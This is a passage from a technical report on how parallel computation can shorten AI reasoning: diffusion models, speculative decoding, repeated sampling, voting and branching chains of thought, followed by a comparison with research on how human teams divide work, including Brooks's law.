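Svete and Sabharwal reach a much more favourable conclusion about masked diffusion. They prove that it can solve every problem that a chain of thought can, in the same number of steps. The simplest way is to fill one blank at a time. Their construction needs many more blanks, though, because it makes a network that uses the text on both sides of each position behave like one that uses only the text before it. For a question of 100 tokens and a chain of 1,000, it uses 1,000 + 1,100² = 1,211,000 positions.

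Masked diffusion can also work faster on problems that divide well. It can track the five cups through n shuffles in a number of steps that grows with log n rather than with n. In general, it is as powerful as a looped and padded transformer, with denoising steps in place of loops, so it too can solve every problem in NC quickly if it has enough blanks. Svete and Sabharwal expect no such speedup on P-complete problems such as evaluating a circuit, for which they consider an ordinary chain of thought more efficient.

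### Why both can be right

The two results make different assumptions about what the network can predict and how the order is chosen. Svete and Sabharwal show this with another theorem, under which a masked diffusion model that fills its blanks in random order can solve only AC0 problems if its network gives the correct probabilities for every blank in every partly filled text. AC0 is the even smaller class that their fixed-depth networks can solve in a single pass.

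For example, suppose the model has to write the arrangement of the cups after each of 1,000 shuffles. With a random order, it may have to write the last arrangement while all the others are still blank. A network that always answers correctly must therefore be able to work out the last arrangement directly from the list of shuffles, so it gains nothing from writing the others first. If the problem is too hard for a single pass, no such network exists.

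When the program can choose the order, the network doesn't have to get everything right, because the program can leave the last arrangement blank until it has written the one before. The network then only has to apply a single shuffle. The model in Svete and Sabharwal's main results chooses its order in this way and can also rewrite earlier tokens.

| Result | Kind of diffusion | Assumptions | Problems it can solve |
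|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Continuous | The network has learned the score well, and d doesn't grow with the question | Only TC0, however many steps |
| Liu | Continuous | The network doesn't have to match any score | Any that a computer can |
| Svete and Sabharwal, random order | Masked | The network is right about every blank at every stage | Only AC0 |
| Svete and Sabharwal, chosen order | Masked | The network is right about the blanks it chooses to fill | All that a chain of thought can, in as many steps |

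Liu and colleagues' theorem can apply even when the answer is long. If only one chain of reasoning is correct, it is a single point, so d is zero even if the chain has thousands of tokens. If many chains are correct and their variety grows quickly with the length of the question, the theorem no longer applies, but this doesn't show that the model can solve harder problems. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) argues that continuous diffusion models can reach TC1, where circuit depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Unless TC1 equals TC0, a model that does so must violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

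Svete and Sabharwal's chosen order is closer to how people use masked diffusion, since programs usually start with the blanks where the model is most confident. But they prove only that suitable networks exist, and they suspect that the planning their proofs require would be hard to learn. Lee and colleagues found related evidence in Sudoku, where a shallow model failed when they restricted the order in which it could fill the grid, but a model that ran some of its layers repeatedly within each step succeeded. A model that can't leave hard blanks until they become easier seems to need more depth in each pass.

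### DiffusionGemma and Mercury

Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model, in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, the model starts with 256 random tokens instead of blanks and refines the whole block over several passes. Google describes the method as block-autoregressive, so each block must still wait for the previous one. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 40 blocks in sequence.

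In Google's own tests, DiffusionGemma wrote 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for the ordinary Gemma 4 of the same size. This agrees with the "up to 4x" speedup claimed in *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), but the faster model did worse on every quality test. NVIDIA lists DiffusionGemma's scores as 77.6% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Tech Jacks Solutions gives 82.6% and 82.3% for the ordinary model and notes that all these figures come from Google. On the science questions, DiffusionGemma made about one and a half times as many mistakes. We can't attribute all of this difference to parallel writing, because Google also trained the two models differently.

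Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury. Its announcement *Diffusion at Scale*, published in October 2026, says that Mercury 3 writes 1,068 tokens per second. Inception claims that Mercury 3 runs four to eight times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, two models designed for speed, and matches or beats them in quality. It also says that Mercury 3 is over 40 times larger than the first Mercury and just as fast. These are Inception's own claims, and the customer praise in the announcement isn't an independent test either.

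Independent measurements of earlier versions confirm that they are fast, but the measured speeds vary widely. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) reproduces a June figure from the testing company Artificial Analysis of 1,075 tokens per second for Mercury 2, three times the speed of the next model on the list. But Artificial Analysis' *Inception* gives 455 for the same model and 728 for Mercury 2.5. It also reports that Mercury 2.5 takes 3.63 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, long enough to write about 2,600 tokens at its measured speed. A short answer may therefore take much longer than the tokens-per-second figure suggests.

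Kang and colleagues tested the first Mercury on their queue tasks, with 5 to 20 customers. It reversed the queues almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling them dropped sharply as they got longer. Ordinary models did better at shuffling than at reversing. The first Mercury evidently didn't slow down enough when its tokens depended strongly on one another. Running the same test on Mercury 3 would show whether Inception has fixed this.

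### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding is another way to get several tokens from one pass of a large model, and it leaves the probabilities of the output unchanged. Svete and Sabharwal cite a 2023 paper by Leviathan and colleagues for the method. A small, fast model drafts several tokens one at a time. The large model can then check them all in one pass because the whole draft is already written, like a text in training. It checks each token against the ones before it, so it would reject "City" after "New".

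To keep the large model's probabilities unchanged, the program accepts a drafted token with probability p/q, or always if p is greater than q, where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the small model's. If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

Suppose the small model proposes "New" 80% of the time and "Mexico" 20%, while the large model gives each 50%. The program accepts a proposed "New" with probability 50/80, so it outputs "New" in 50% of all cases. It accepts every proposed "Mexico" (20% of cases) and replaces each rejected "New" (30%) with "Mexico". Each word then appears exactly half the time, as it would if the large model had written the text alone.

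The time saved depends on how often the small model guesses right. If the program accepts each token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft has k tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a)

tokens, including the replacement, or one further token if the entire draft passes. With four drafted tokens and a at 80%, this gives 3.4. If each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the speedup is 2.8. With a at 50% it is only 1.6. Even with an infinitely fast small model and an unlimited draft, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − a), which is five when a is 80%. This resembles Amdahl's ceiling, with the tokens that the small model fails to guess as the serial part.

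As with parareal, the gain depends on how good the cheap guess is.

### Fewer steps or busier chips

Tokens per second is a poor measure of how many dependent steps a model has saved. When an ordinary model serves one user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Processing 256 positions in one pass therefore takes much less time than 256 separate passes. Diffusion and speculative decoding use the idle circuits to do more arithmetic in fewer passes.

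DiffusionGemma took 30 passes in Google's Sudoku demonstration. If it also took 30 to write a 256-token block of text, it would write 8.5 tokens per pass, and an ordinary model, which writes one token per pass, would need 8.5 times as many passes in sequence. The measured speedup is only 3.7-fold, which would mean that each DiffusionGemma pass took 2.3 times as long. Faster memory, by contrast, would shorten each pass of an ordinary model without changing the number of passes.

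But when many people use the model at once, a chip that can process 256 positions per pass can run an ordinary model to write one token for each of 256 users. A diffusion model that uses the pass for one user's block writes only 8.5 tokens. The Decoder reports that Google warns DiffusionGemma can therefore cost more to run than an ordinary model in a busy data centre.

The wait for a long chain of thought depends on how many passes it takes and how long each one lasts. Both methods save passes when the next few tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase or a line copied from the question. They probably save far fewer at tokens that determine how an argument continues, because the small model's predictions are least reliable there, and a diffusion model that fills in several such tokens at once risks combining parts of different arguments.

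## Many chains of thought at once: sampling, voting and branching

Speculative decoding and diffusion shorten the wait for a single chain of thought. Extra chips can also run several copies of a model on the same question. The copies can work independently until a checker finds a correct answer, or they can vote on the answer. A single chain can split into branches, which different copies write at the same time and which then rejoin.

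### Attempts with a checker

Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, recognises a correct solution. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

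We can turn this into a speedup. A lone copy that makes one attempt after another needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 here. A hundred copies working in rounds have a 63% chance of success in each round, so they need about 1.6 rounds on average and are 63 times as fast. In general,

S = (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p

| Copies | Chance per round, p = 1% | Speedup, p = 1% | Chance per round, p = 50% | Speedup, p = 50% |
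|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6 | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 63 | almost 100% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 100 | almost 100% | 2.0 |

The speedup from running attempts in parallel can't exceed 1/p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A hundred copies can be useful on a problem that the model rarely solves, but only about two are useful on one that it solves half the time. Even with unlimited copies, finding a solution takes as long as one complete attempt.

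The formula treats attempts as independent, each with the same probability p of success. If the model misreads a question every time, p is zero, and sampling more attempts won't help.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, one open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. With five attempts, the open model solved more faults than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the price.

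If the open model's chance of success had been 15.9% on every fault, it would have solved over 99% of them with thirty attempts at each. Its chance must therefore have been much higher on some faults than on others. A more extreme case is the small model Gemma-2B, which solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. It would have solved 86% in 10,000 attempts if its chance had been the same on every problem. The average success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to how many problems a model will solve with more attempts.

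Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that its training included too little code. If Pythia had a 0.03% chance of solving a given problem on each attempt, it would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, so its chance per attempt was probably lower. Failures alone can't show whether it was exactly zero.

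The checker can also limit the gain. Suppose that tests pass every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of the model's programs are correct, about half of those that pass are wrong. If only 0.1% are correct, about nine in ten of those that pass are wrong. Real tests can also reject some correct programs, as Brown and colleagues found for 35 of 122 programming problems.

### Voting

Without a checker, the simplest way to choose among the answers is to take the most common one. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time. A vote among three attempts is right 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35% and 2% of the time. Adding votes makes the answer that each attempt favors more likely to win, even if that answer is wrong.

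The right answer can win a vote without a majority. If 30% of attempts give it and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a large vote will almost always be right. But if 30% are right and 45% make the same mistake, that mistake will almost always win. As votes are added, accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

Brown and colleagues saw this on a set of mathematics problems. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting, or from using another model to score the answers, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. So for more than half the problems, the model had produced a correct answer that these methods failed to pick.

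Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since coverage here required only the right final result. Brown and colleagues manually checked 105 chains that reached correct answers on an easier set of problems and found sound reasoning in 96. At least on those problems, then, a better checker would have had soundly reasoned chains to choose from.

Voting gives a better answer in the same time. It doesn't shorten the wait, because each copy still has to finish its chain, so it is closer to Gustafson's use of extra workers than to Amdahl's.

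### One long chain or many short ones

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) looked for a task on which no practical number of short chains could replace a long one. A model receives a shuffled list of a network's connections, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to work out which destination the starting point connects to.

A single chain can provably solve this task if its length may grow as a fixed power of the network's size. If every chain has a fixed length, a vote among them does hardly better than chance, even if the number of chains grows as a fixed power of that size. This is because each short chain is a calculation of fixed depth, and counting the votes adds only a little more depth. The proof again relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption.

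A second set of proofs uses a simplified model in which a chain looks up the neighbours of one point at a time. If the network has two separate paths of 100 links each, 99 look-ups are enough to find the answer, but a chain limited to 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time.

In their experiments, the networks had junctions with dead ends and detours. Small transformers that had learned to write only the shortest route couldn't see ahead and had to guess at each junction. They had three ways to go at the first junction and four at each later one, so the chance of guessing the whole route through d junctions was

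1/(3 × 4^(d−1))

A single short chain has a 1/48 chance of finding the route with three junctions and a 1/768 chance with five. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 63% chance of finding it takes 48 chains in the smaller network and 768 in the larger. The measured results for three junctions followed this formula closely. Each extra junction quadruples the number of short chains needed, but lengthens a chain that can turn back by only a limited amount. Transformers trained to write out their whole search, including the dead ends, solved the task perfectly with one chain.

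Three larger reasoning models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing on a related task, and voting helped only beyond that point. They used many of those tokens to describe their general approach.

Despite these results, finding a route can take few successive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for the railway network needs only ten rounds for 1,024 stations. Independent chains fail because no chain can use what another has found.

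### When more chains are the better use

Longer chains aren't always better, even on hard questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains that the same model wrote for the same question. On mathematics tests, the shortest chain was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one, and the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several competition problems, accuracy rose with chain length up to a point, then fell.

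A chain may be long because the model has gone wrong and is trying to recover, so these results don't show that cutting it off early would help. They do suggest running several copies and stopping them all when the first one finishes. If five copies run and the shortest chain is 40% shorter than average, the wait falls by 40% but the total computation triples.

When compute is held equal, the results of comparisons differ by task. In Aggarwal and Welleck's experiment on competition mathematics, one longer chain did better than a vote among shorter ones. Brown and colleagues compared many attempts by a small Llama model with fewer attempts by one almost nine times its size, using the same amount of compute. The small model had higher coverage on three mathematics collections, while the large one was almost always better at competitive programming. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that adding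 chains becomes more efficient than lengthening them once each chain is long enough, although in their small transformers a longer chain always made better use of a fixed number of tokens.

How much parallel chains help depends on how soon mistakes show. Suppose a puzzle requires a sequence of five decisions, each with four options, and only one sequence is correct. If a wrong option fails as soon as the model tries it, a single chain needs an average of 2.5 tries per decision, or 12.5 in total. Even 1,024 independent guesses at the whole sequence would have only a 63% chance of including the correct one. But if mistakes show only at the end, a single chain may have to try about 512 complete sequences. In that case, 1,024 copies of the model, each trying a different sequence, can finish in the time it takes to try one.

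Long chains therefore work better when each step gives useful information about the next. Many attempts help when one chain is long enough to reach the answer but often starts on the wrong approach, and checking an answer takes little compute. Without a checker, they help only if the wrong answers differ from one another.

### Chains that split and rejoin

In the puzzle whose wrong options fail immediately, four copies could try the four options for one decision at the same time, share the result and go on to the next decision. They would finish in five steps instead of 12.5. Branching systems try to do this within a chain of thought. The model outlines several tasks, a program starts a copy of the model on each, and the main chain continues from their combined text.

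Several groups trained models in 2025 to decide when to branch. Pan and colleagues' adaptive parallel reasoning used only artificial problems. *Multiverse* (2025) turned existing chains of thought into branching ones, rewriting each branch so that it makes sense without the others. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *ThreadWeaver* from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. They first had GPT-5 rewrite 959 of the model's chains of thought into branching form as training examples. Later they rewarded the model for correct answers, with a small bonus for moving tokens off the longest path.

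The table compares ThreadWeaver with the same model after equivalent training without branches. AIME is a competition for strong school students.

| Measure | One chain | ThreadWeaver |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| Total tokens, AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 21,100 |
| Longest path, AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 16,900 |
| Average accuracy, six mathematics tests | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Average longest path, six tests | 15,100 | 13,200 |
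| Measured time, 50 problems | 162 s | 142 s |

Dividing ThreadWeaver's total tokens by its longest path on AIME 2024 gives 1.25. The true speedup is nearer 1.15, because the ordinary model needs fewer tokens in total than ThreadWeaver. The lower figure follows Shi's rule that a parallel method should be compared with the best one-worker method. *Multiverse*, which uses a model four times as large, has a token ratio of 1.18 and 53.8% accuracy on the same competition. The two systems started from different models, so branching may not explain the difference in accuracy.

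On the 50 problems, the measured speedup from using four graphics processors instead of one was 1.14. Amdahl's formula gives a serial fraction of 83%, which includes delays from starting the branches and waiting for the slowest one. If three branches take 1,000 tokens each and a fourth takes 3,000, running all four at once is only twice as fast as running them one after another. *Second Thought* (2026) identifies this wait as a general weakness of parallel reasoning.

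The speedup also varies widely between problems. Lian and colleagues report averages from 1.03 on AIME 2025 to 1.53 on Minerva Math, where many problems contain separate calculations or checks. The highest speedup on a single problem was 3.56. The bonus for branching stops growing once 40% of the tokens lie off the longest path. On AIME 2024 only about 20% did, so the limit on the bonus probably wasn't the main thing holding back the speedup.

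Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parason* that earlier systems missed much of the available parallelism because they concentrated on subtasks whose results are all needed. Models also spend much of their reasoning on trials, alternative approaches of which one may be enough. They classified the steps that could run in parallel in the reasoning of nine models, using summaries for the commercial models because the companies hide the full chains. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, trials made up 50.6% to 76.1% of those steps. These percentages leave out the steps that can't run in parallel, so they don't give a serial fraction.

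The speedup depends on whether one successful branch is enough or every branch is needed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model has to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10. It lists eight trials, of which only 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 works. One copy of the model trying them in random order would need 4.5 trials on average to find it, so eight copies working in parallel would be 4.5 times as fast. If all eight results were needed, they would be eight times as fast. Zhang and colleagues report an average speedup of about 1.7, with competitive accuracy, for a model they trained to use both kinds of branch.

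In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) let branches send messages directly to one another before they rejoin. With this method, a specially trained model solved 25-by-25 Sudokus that were still difficult for ordinary and branching chains. The messages make the branches less independent, but each branch has to keep less text in context.

### Sixty-eight open problems

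Repeated attempts matter most on problems that the best models rarely solve. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a benchmark of 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open that August, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them for their difficulty and interest. A solution must be a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so wrong arguments can't pass as they might in a vote.

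According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each made one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varying setups. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports the combined results of all the attempts.

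| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

Astra solved five conjectures at least once, but the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Its chances of success were as uneven across conjectures as those in Brown and colleagues' experiments were across problems. Fourteen of the 192 attempts in the table succeeded. If every conjecture had the same 7.3% chance of being solved on each attempt, that number of attempts would have solved about thirteen conjectures.

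Three failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, because a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. The 172 failures together make it unlikely that Astra's average chance on those conjectures was above 1.7% per attempt. At a 1% chance and $500 an attempt, a hundred more attempts at one conjecture would cost $50,000 and have a 37% chance of all failing.

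On problem 74, by contrast, the model succeeded every time. Its six attempts took just under 11 hours on average and the fastest took five, so six copies running side by side would have been about twice as fast as one. Much of their work would also have been redundant. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs, and they consider the two disproofs of problem 1 essentially the same.

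More computation also produced more solutions in a test with human referees. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems with known but unpublished solutions. Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times the price. With only ten problems, luck may explain part of the difference in the number solved.

The results also depend on which model makes the attempts. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Other methods or models had therefore solved some of the conjectures on which Astra had failed every time within two months of its attempts.

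## Human teams dividing one problem

A person who joins a project has to learn about it first, usually from colleagues who stop their own work to explain it, whereas an extra copy of a language model starts with the same knowledge as the other copies and can begin work at once. A human team may be slow because its members spend their time on coordination, or because some steps of the problem can't start until others finish. Someone who knows only when the team finished can't tell these two delays apart.

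### Brooks's late project

Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's Operating System/360 project, blamed many late programs on the habit of treating people and months as interchangeable. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he says they are interchangeable for picking cotton, because the pickers can divide the field and don't need to talk. Debugging is harder to divide because programmers often have to fix one error before they can find the next. By his rule of thumb, testing takes half of a software schedule, planning a third and coding a sixth. Even if extra people could finish the planning and coding instantly, the project would still take half as long as before if testing went no faster.

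Many jobs can be split up only if the workers talk to each other. Training time grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, but communication time can grow much faster, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair has to talk for one hour a week. Each member of a team of n spends n − 1 hours talking, which leaves the team n(41 − n) hours for other work. A team of 20 has 420 hours, 10.5 times as many as one person, but a team of 40 has only 40 hours, the same as one person. Gunther's formula also includes a term proportional to the number of pairs.

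In Brooks's main example, three people are due to finish a 12-person-month job in four months, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people make progress that month. The table shows when the project ends under different assumptions.

| Decision after two months | Work left when the final team starts | Project ends after |
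|---|---|---|
| Keep three people | 9 person-months | 5.0 months |
| Add two who need no training | 9 person-months | 3.8 months |
| Add two, with a month of training | 7 person-months | 4.4 months |
| The same, with 3 person-months lost to redividing and testing | 10 person-months | 5.0 months |
| The same, with 5 person-months lost | 12 person-months | 5.4 months |

Training alone doesn't make this project later. Five people finish later than the original three only if redividing the job and testing it takes more than three person-months, a third of the work that remained. Brooks estimates that the project would be about as late as if nobody had joined. He says he is "oversimplifying outrageously" when he states his law that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

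He also distinguishes two limits that are unrelated to coordination. The number of months a job takes depends on which steps must be done in order, and the number of people who can usefully work on it depends on how many independent subtasks it has. This report calls the first limit the job's span and the second its breadth.

A manager can find out why a team is slow by looking at how its members spend their time. If the team is slow because steps must be done in order, the extra people wait and the total work stays the same. Coordination, by contrast, keeps everyone busy and adds to the total work.

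Reorganising the team helps only with coordination. Twenty people form 190 pairs, but four groups of five whose leaders also talk to one another form only 46. On Operating System/360, every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which came to over 10,000 pages. Brooks (1995) admits in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* that he was wrong to defend this practice, and thinks programmers work best if they know how to use one another's parts of the program without having to know what is inside them.

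### Testing Brooks's law

Brooks's law is hard to test because nobody knows when a late project would have finished without the new people. McConnell (1999) describes a project that took 16 months instead of the 14 its managers expected. If the 14-month estimate was unrealistic, the new people may have shortened the delay.

Simulation avoids this problem because researchers can run the same simulated project with and without new staff. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation*, Abdel-Hamid found that turnover, hiring and the time newcomers need to settle in could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. But such a result depends on how much effort the model assumes training and communication take.

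In records of real projects, however, large teams didn't take notably longer than average, according to QSM, a company that sells tools for estimating software projects. Their projects had more defects and cost three times the average for a program of 50,000 lines and almost eight times for one of a million lines. This comparison is weak evidence about adding people late, because many of the teams may have been large from the start, but it suggests that managers can spend a great deal on extra staff without saving any time. Communications of the ACM (2019) accepts that 36 people can't do in a month what three do in a year, but objects to concluding from this that extra people always cause delay.

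*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) compared 201 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website that records every change. The teams ranged from 2 to 1,711 people. Among teams with similar patterns of who edits whose code, doubling the team size was associated with 22% to 30% less output per member. Total output therefore rose by 40% to 56% with each doubling, so a team of 64 would produce about five to nine times as much as a team of two. Psychologists call the loss per person the Ringelmann effect, after a researcher who described it in 1913. It is much weaker than Brooks's law, under which the extra people would delay the whole project.

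Even this loss may not come from coordination. Gote and colleagues count everyone who contributed code within a 42-week window as a team member. If ten regular programmers gain ninety helpers who each correct one line, output per member falls by almost 90%, although nobody works more slowly. Teams whose members more often edited other people's code also produced less per person, which is better evidence that coordination reduces output.

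*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) defends the opposite claim, that output grows faster than the team. The choice of projects may explain much of the disagreement. The study it disputes used 58 projects from GitHub's 100 most popular, each with more than 50 active developers, while the sample supporting faster growth was random. A random sample consists mostly of tiny teams. Of the roughly 162,000 projects Gote and colleagues considered suitable, 59% had two to four members.

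Small teams may well gain from growing. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reports that Murić and colleagues found output grew faster than team size in teams of fewer than 20, though this effect weakened beyond ten members. Gote and colleagues found signs of a best size, 7 or 19 members, for two of their eight measures of output, but these signs disappeared when they accounted for who edited whose code.

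The software that extracts the data can also affect a study's conclusions. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three studies of programming teams with four different extraction tools, and the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one study.

### Mapping a typhoon in an hour

Experimenters can assign people to teams at random, which rules out the possibility that large teams simply work on different problems. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 258 people recruited online to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon in the Philippines and record every case of damage, with its type and place. Members could see one another's work and chat, but nobody told them how to divide the job.

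Mao and colleagues scored each map by its F1 score, which combines the share of a team's reports that were correct with the share of 49 known events the team found. A perfect map scores 1. Larger teams made better maps, although many members complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Each extra hour of work seemed to add less than the one before, but this decline wasn't statistically significant.

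People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than those working alone. They also spent about half as much time classifying damage and more time on the easier job of discarding irrelevant messages. They did this even though their pay depended on both their own active time and the team's result. The order of the steps and time spent on coordination can't explain this loss.

Mao and colleagues tested whether working together helped by comparing real teams with pooled reports from people who had worked alone. Small pools did better than real teams of the same size. Pools did best at about eight people and got worse after that, because they accumulated wrong reports as well as right ones. Real teams with 16 or more members scored 0.535 on average, compared with 0.348 for pools of that size.

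This is good evidence that large teams benefit when members correct one another's work, but the pools had nobody to correct theirs. An editor might have rescued much of that work by removing the errors, though this would have taken some time. The evidence also comes from only eight teams of 16 or 32 members. One team of 32 sorted all the messages before the hour was up, so the job may have been too small to show what a team that size could do.

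### Groups and their best members

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues varied the difficulty of a task instead. They had 1,200 people assign imaginary students to rooms, aiming for the highest total score while obeying rules about who could live near whom. They made the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules. Everyone first worked alone, then either alone again or in a group of three.

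On complex tasks, but not simple ones, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and earned more points for the time they spent than the most efficient one. Even on complex tasks, the gain in speed was modest, because a manager who knew which person was fastest could have saved as much time by giving that person the job.

The result may also depend on the setting. *Better together?* (2026) used a room-assignment task with learners and found that groups had an advantage over individuals on the simpler version. The number of parts and rules therefore doesn't seem enough to predict when a group will help.

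Lorge and Solomon's 1955 model covers puzzles whose answer is obvious once somebody finds it. It assumes that a group solves such a puzzle whenever at least one member would have solved it alone. If each of four people has a 20% chance, the group's chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, about three times an individual's chance even though nobody helped anyone else. The same formula applies to repeated attempts by a language model with a checker. It describes attempting the same problem in parallel rather than dividing the work.

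More recent work fits this model fairly well. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (2014) compared 79 groups, averaging four people each, with their own members. On average, the groups scored 9.8 points higher than their average member but only 0.01 points higher than their best member. The best members averaged 51 points. Some groups did much better or worse than their best member, so talking did affect the scores, but the gains and losses cancelled out on average.

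Mao and colleagues cite an exception. Laughlin and colleagues found that groups beat the best individuals at working out which number each letter stood for. In such a puzzle, one person's test can rule out possibilities for everyone, so sharing clues should help more than it does in puzzles that depend on a single insight.

### Ten minutes per person

Everyone in these groups could see the whole problem. Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve hard problems even if each person sees only a small part. Someone splits a question into smaller ones, others split those again, and the answers are passed back up and combined. According to LessWrong's *Ought*, the AI alignment non-profit Ought focuses on this idea.

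If it worked, the gain could be very large. Suppose each question is split into four, and this is repeated five times, giving 1,024 small questions at the bottom. If each split, answer and combination takes someone ten minutes, the total work is 284 hours. The span is 110 minutes (five rounds of splitting, one of answering and five of combining), so the average parallelism is 155. This calculation assumes that people can understand each piece without seeing the rest, and Ought wanted to test that assumption.

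As of July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests, in which one user broke down a question alone (Ought, 2018). The user remembers the original question at every step, so the pieces aren't really isolated. Ought therefore planned to give the pieces to different people, which would show how much harder the task becomes when nobody can see the whole.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, described its experiments with other people as small and said the participants knew the research background. The participants may therefore have guessed the meaning of unclear instructions that would have confused an outsider. Stuhlmüller thought larger experiments were necessary, starting with longer ones that used contractors instead of volunteers.

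In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans described a simpler test. Programmers took turns at mathematical problems they hadn't seen before, each working for ten minutes and then leaving notes for the next person. The relay tested whether people can hand over a line of thought in writing without losing too much of it. It couldn't speed up the work, because only one person worked on a problem at a time.

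Some steps suited the format well. One problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other problems, people spent whole turns cleaning up the notes and working out what to do next. Reading the notes also takes time from each ten-minute turn, and if it takes all ten minutes, there is no time for new work. If it takes six minutes, each turn leaves four, so five people need 50 minutes to do 20 minutes of new work.

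The organisers wanted a sense of how difficult this kind of collaboration is, and one experiment can't settle whether thinking can be divided among people in general. With longer turns, practice or better notes, the participants in the relay might have solved some of the problems they failed to solve. A failure also doesn't show that a problem can't be divided, because the group may have divided it badly.

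Brooks saw similar losses in companies that moved a project from one laboratory to another. In each of about half a dozen cases, the new team effectively started over, despite good documentation and help from some of the original people. These are a manager's recollections rather than measurements, but the newcomers had far more than ten minutes.

### Polymath

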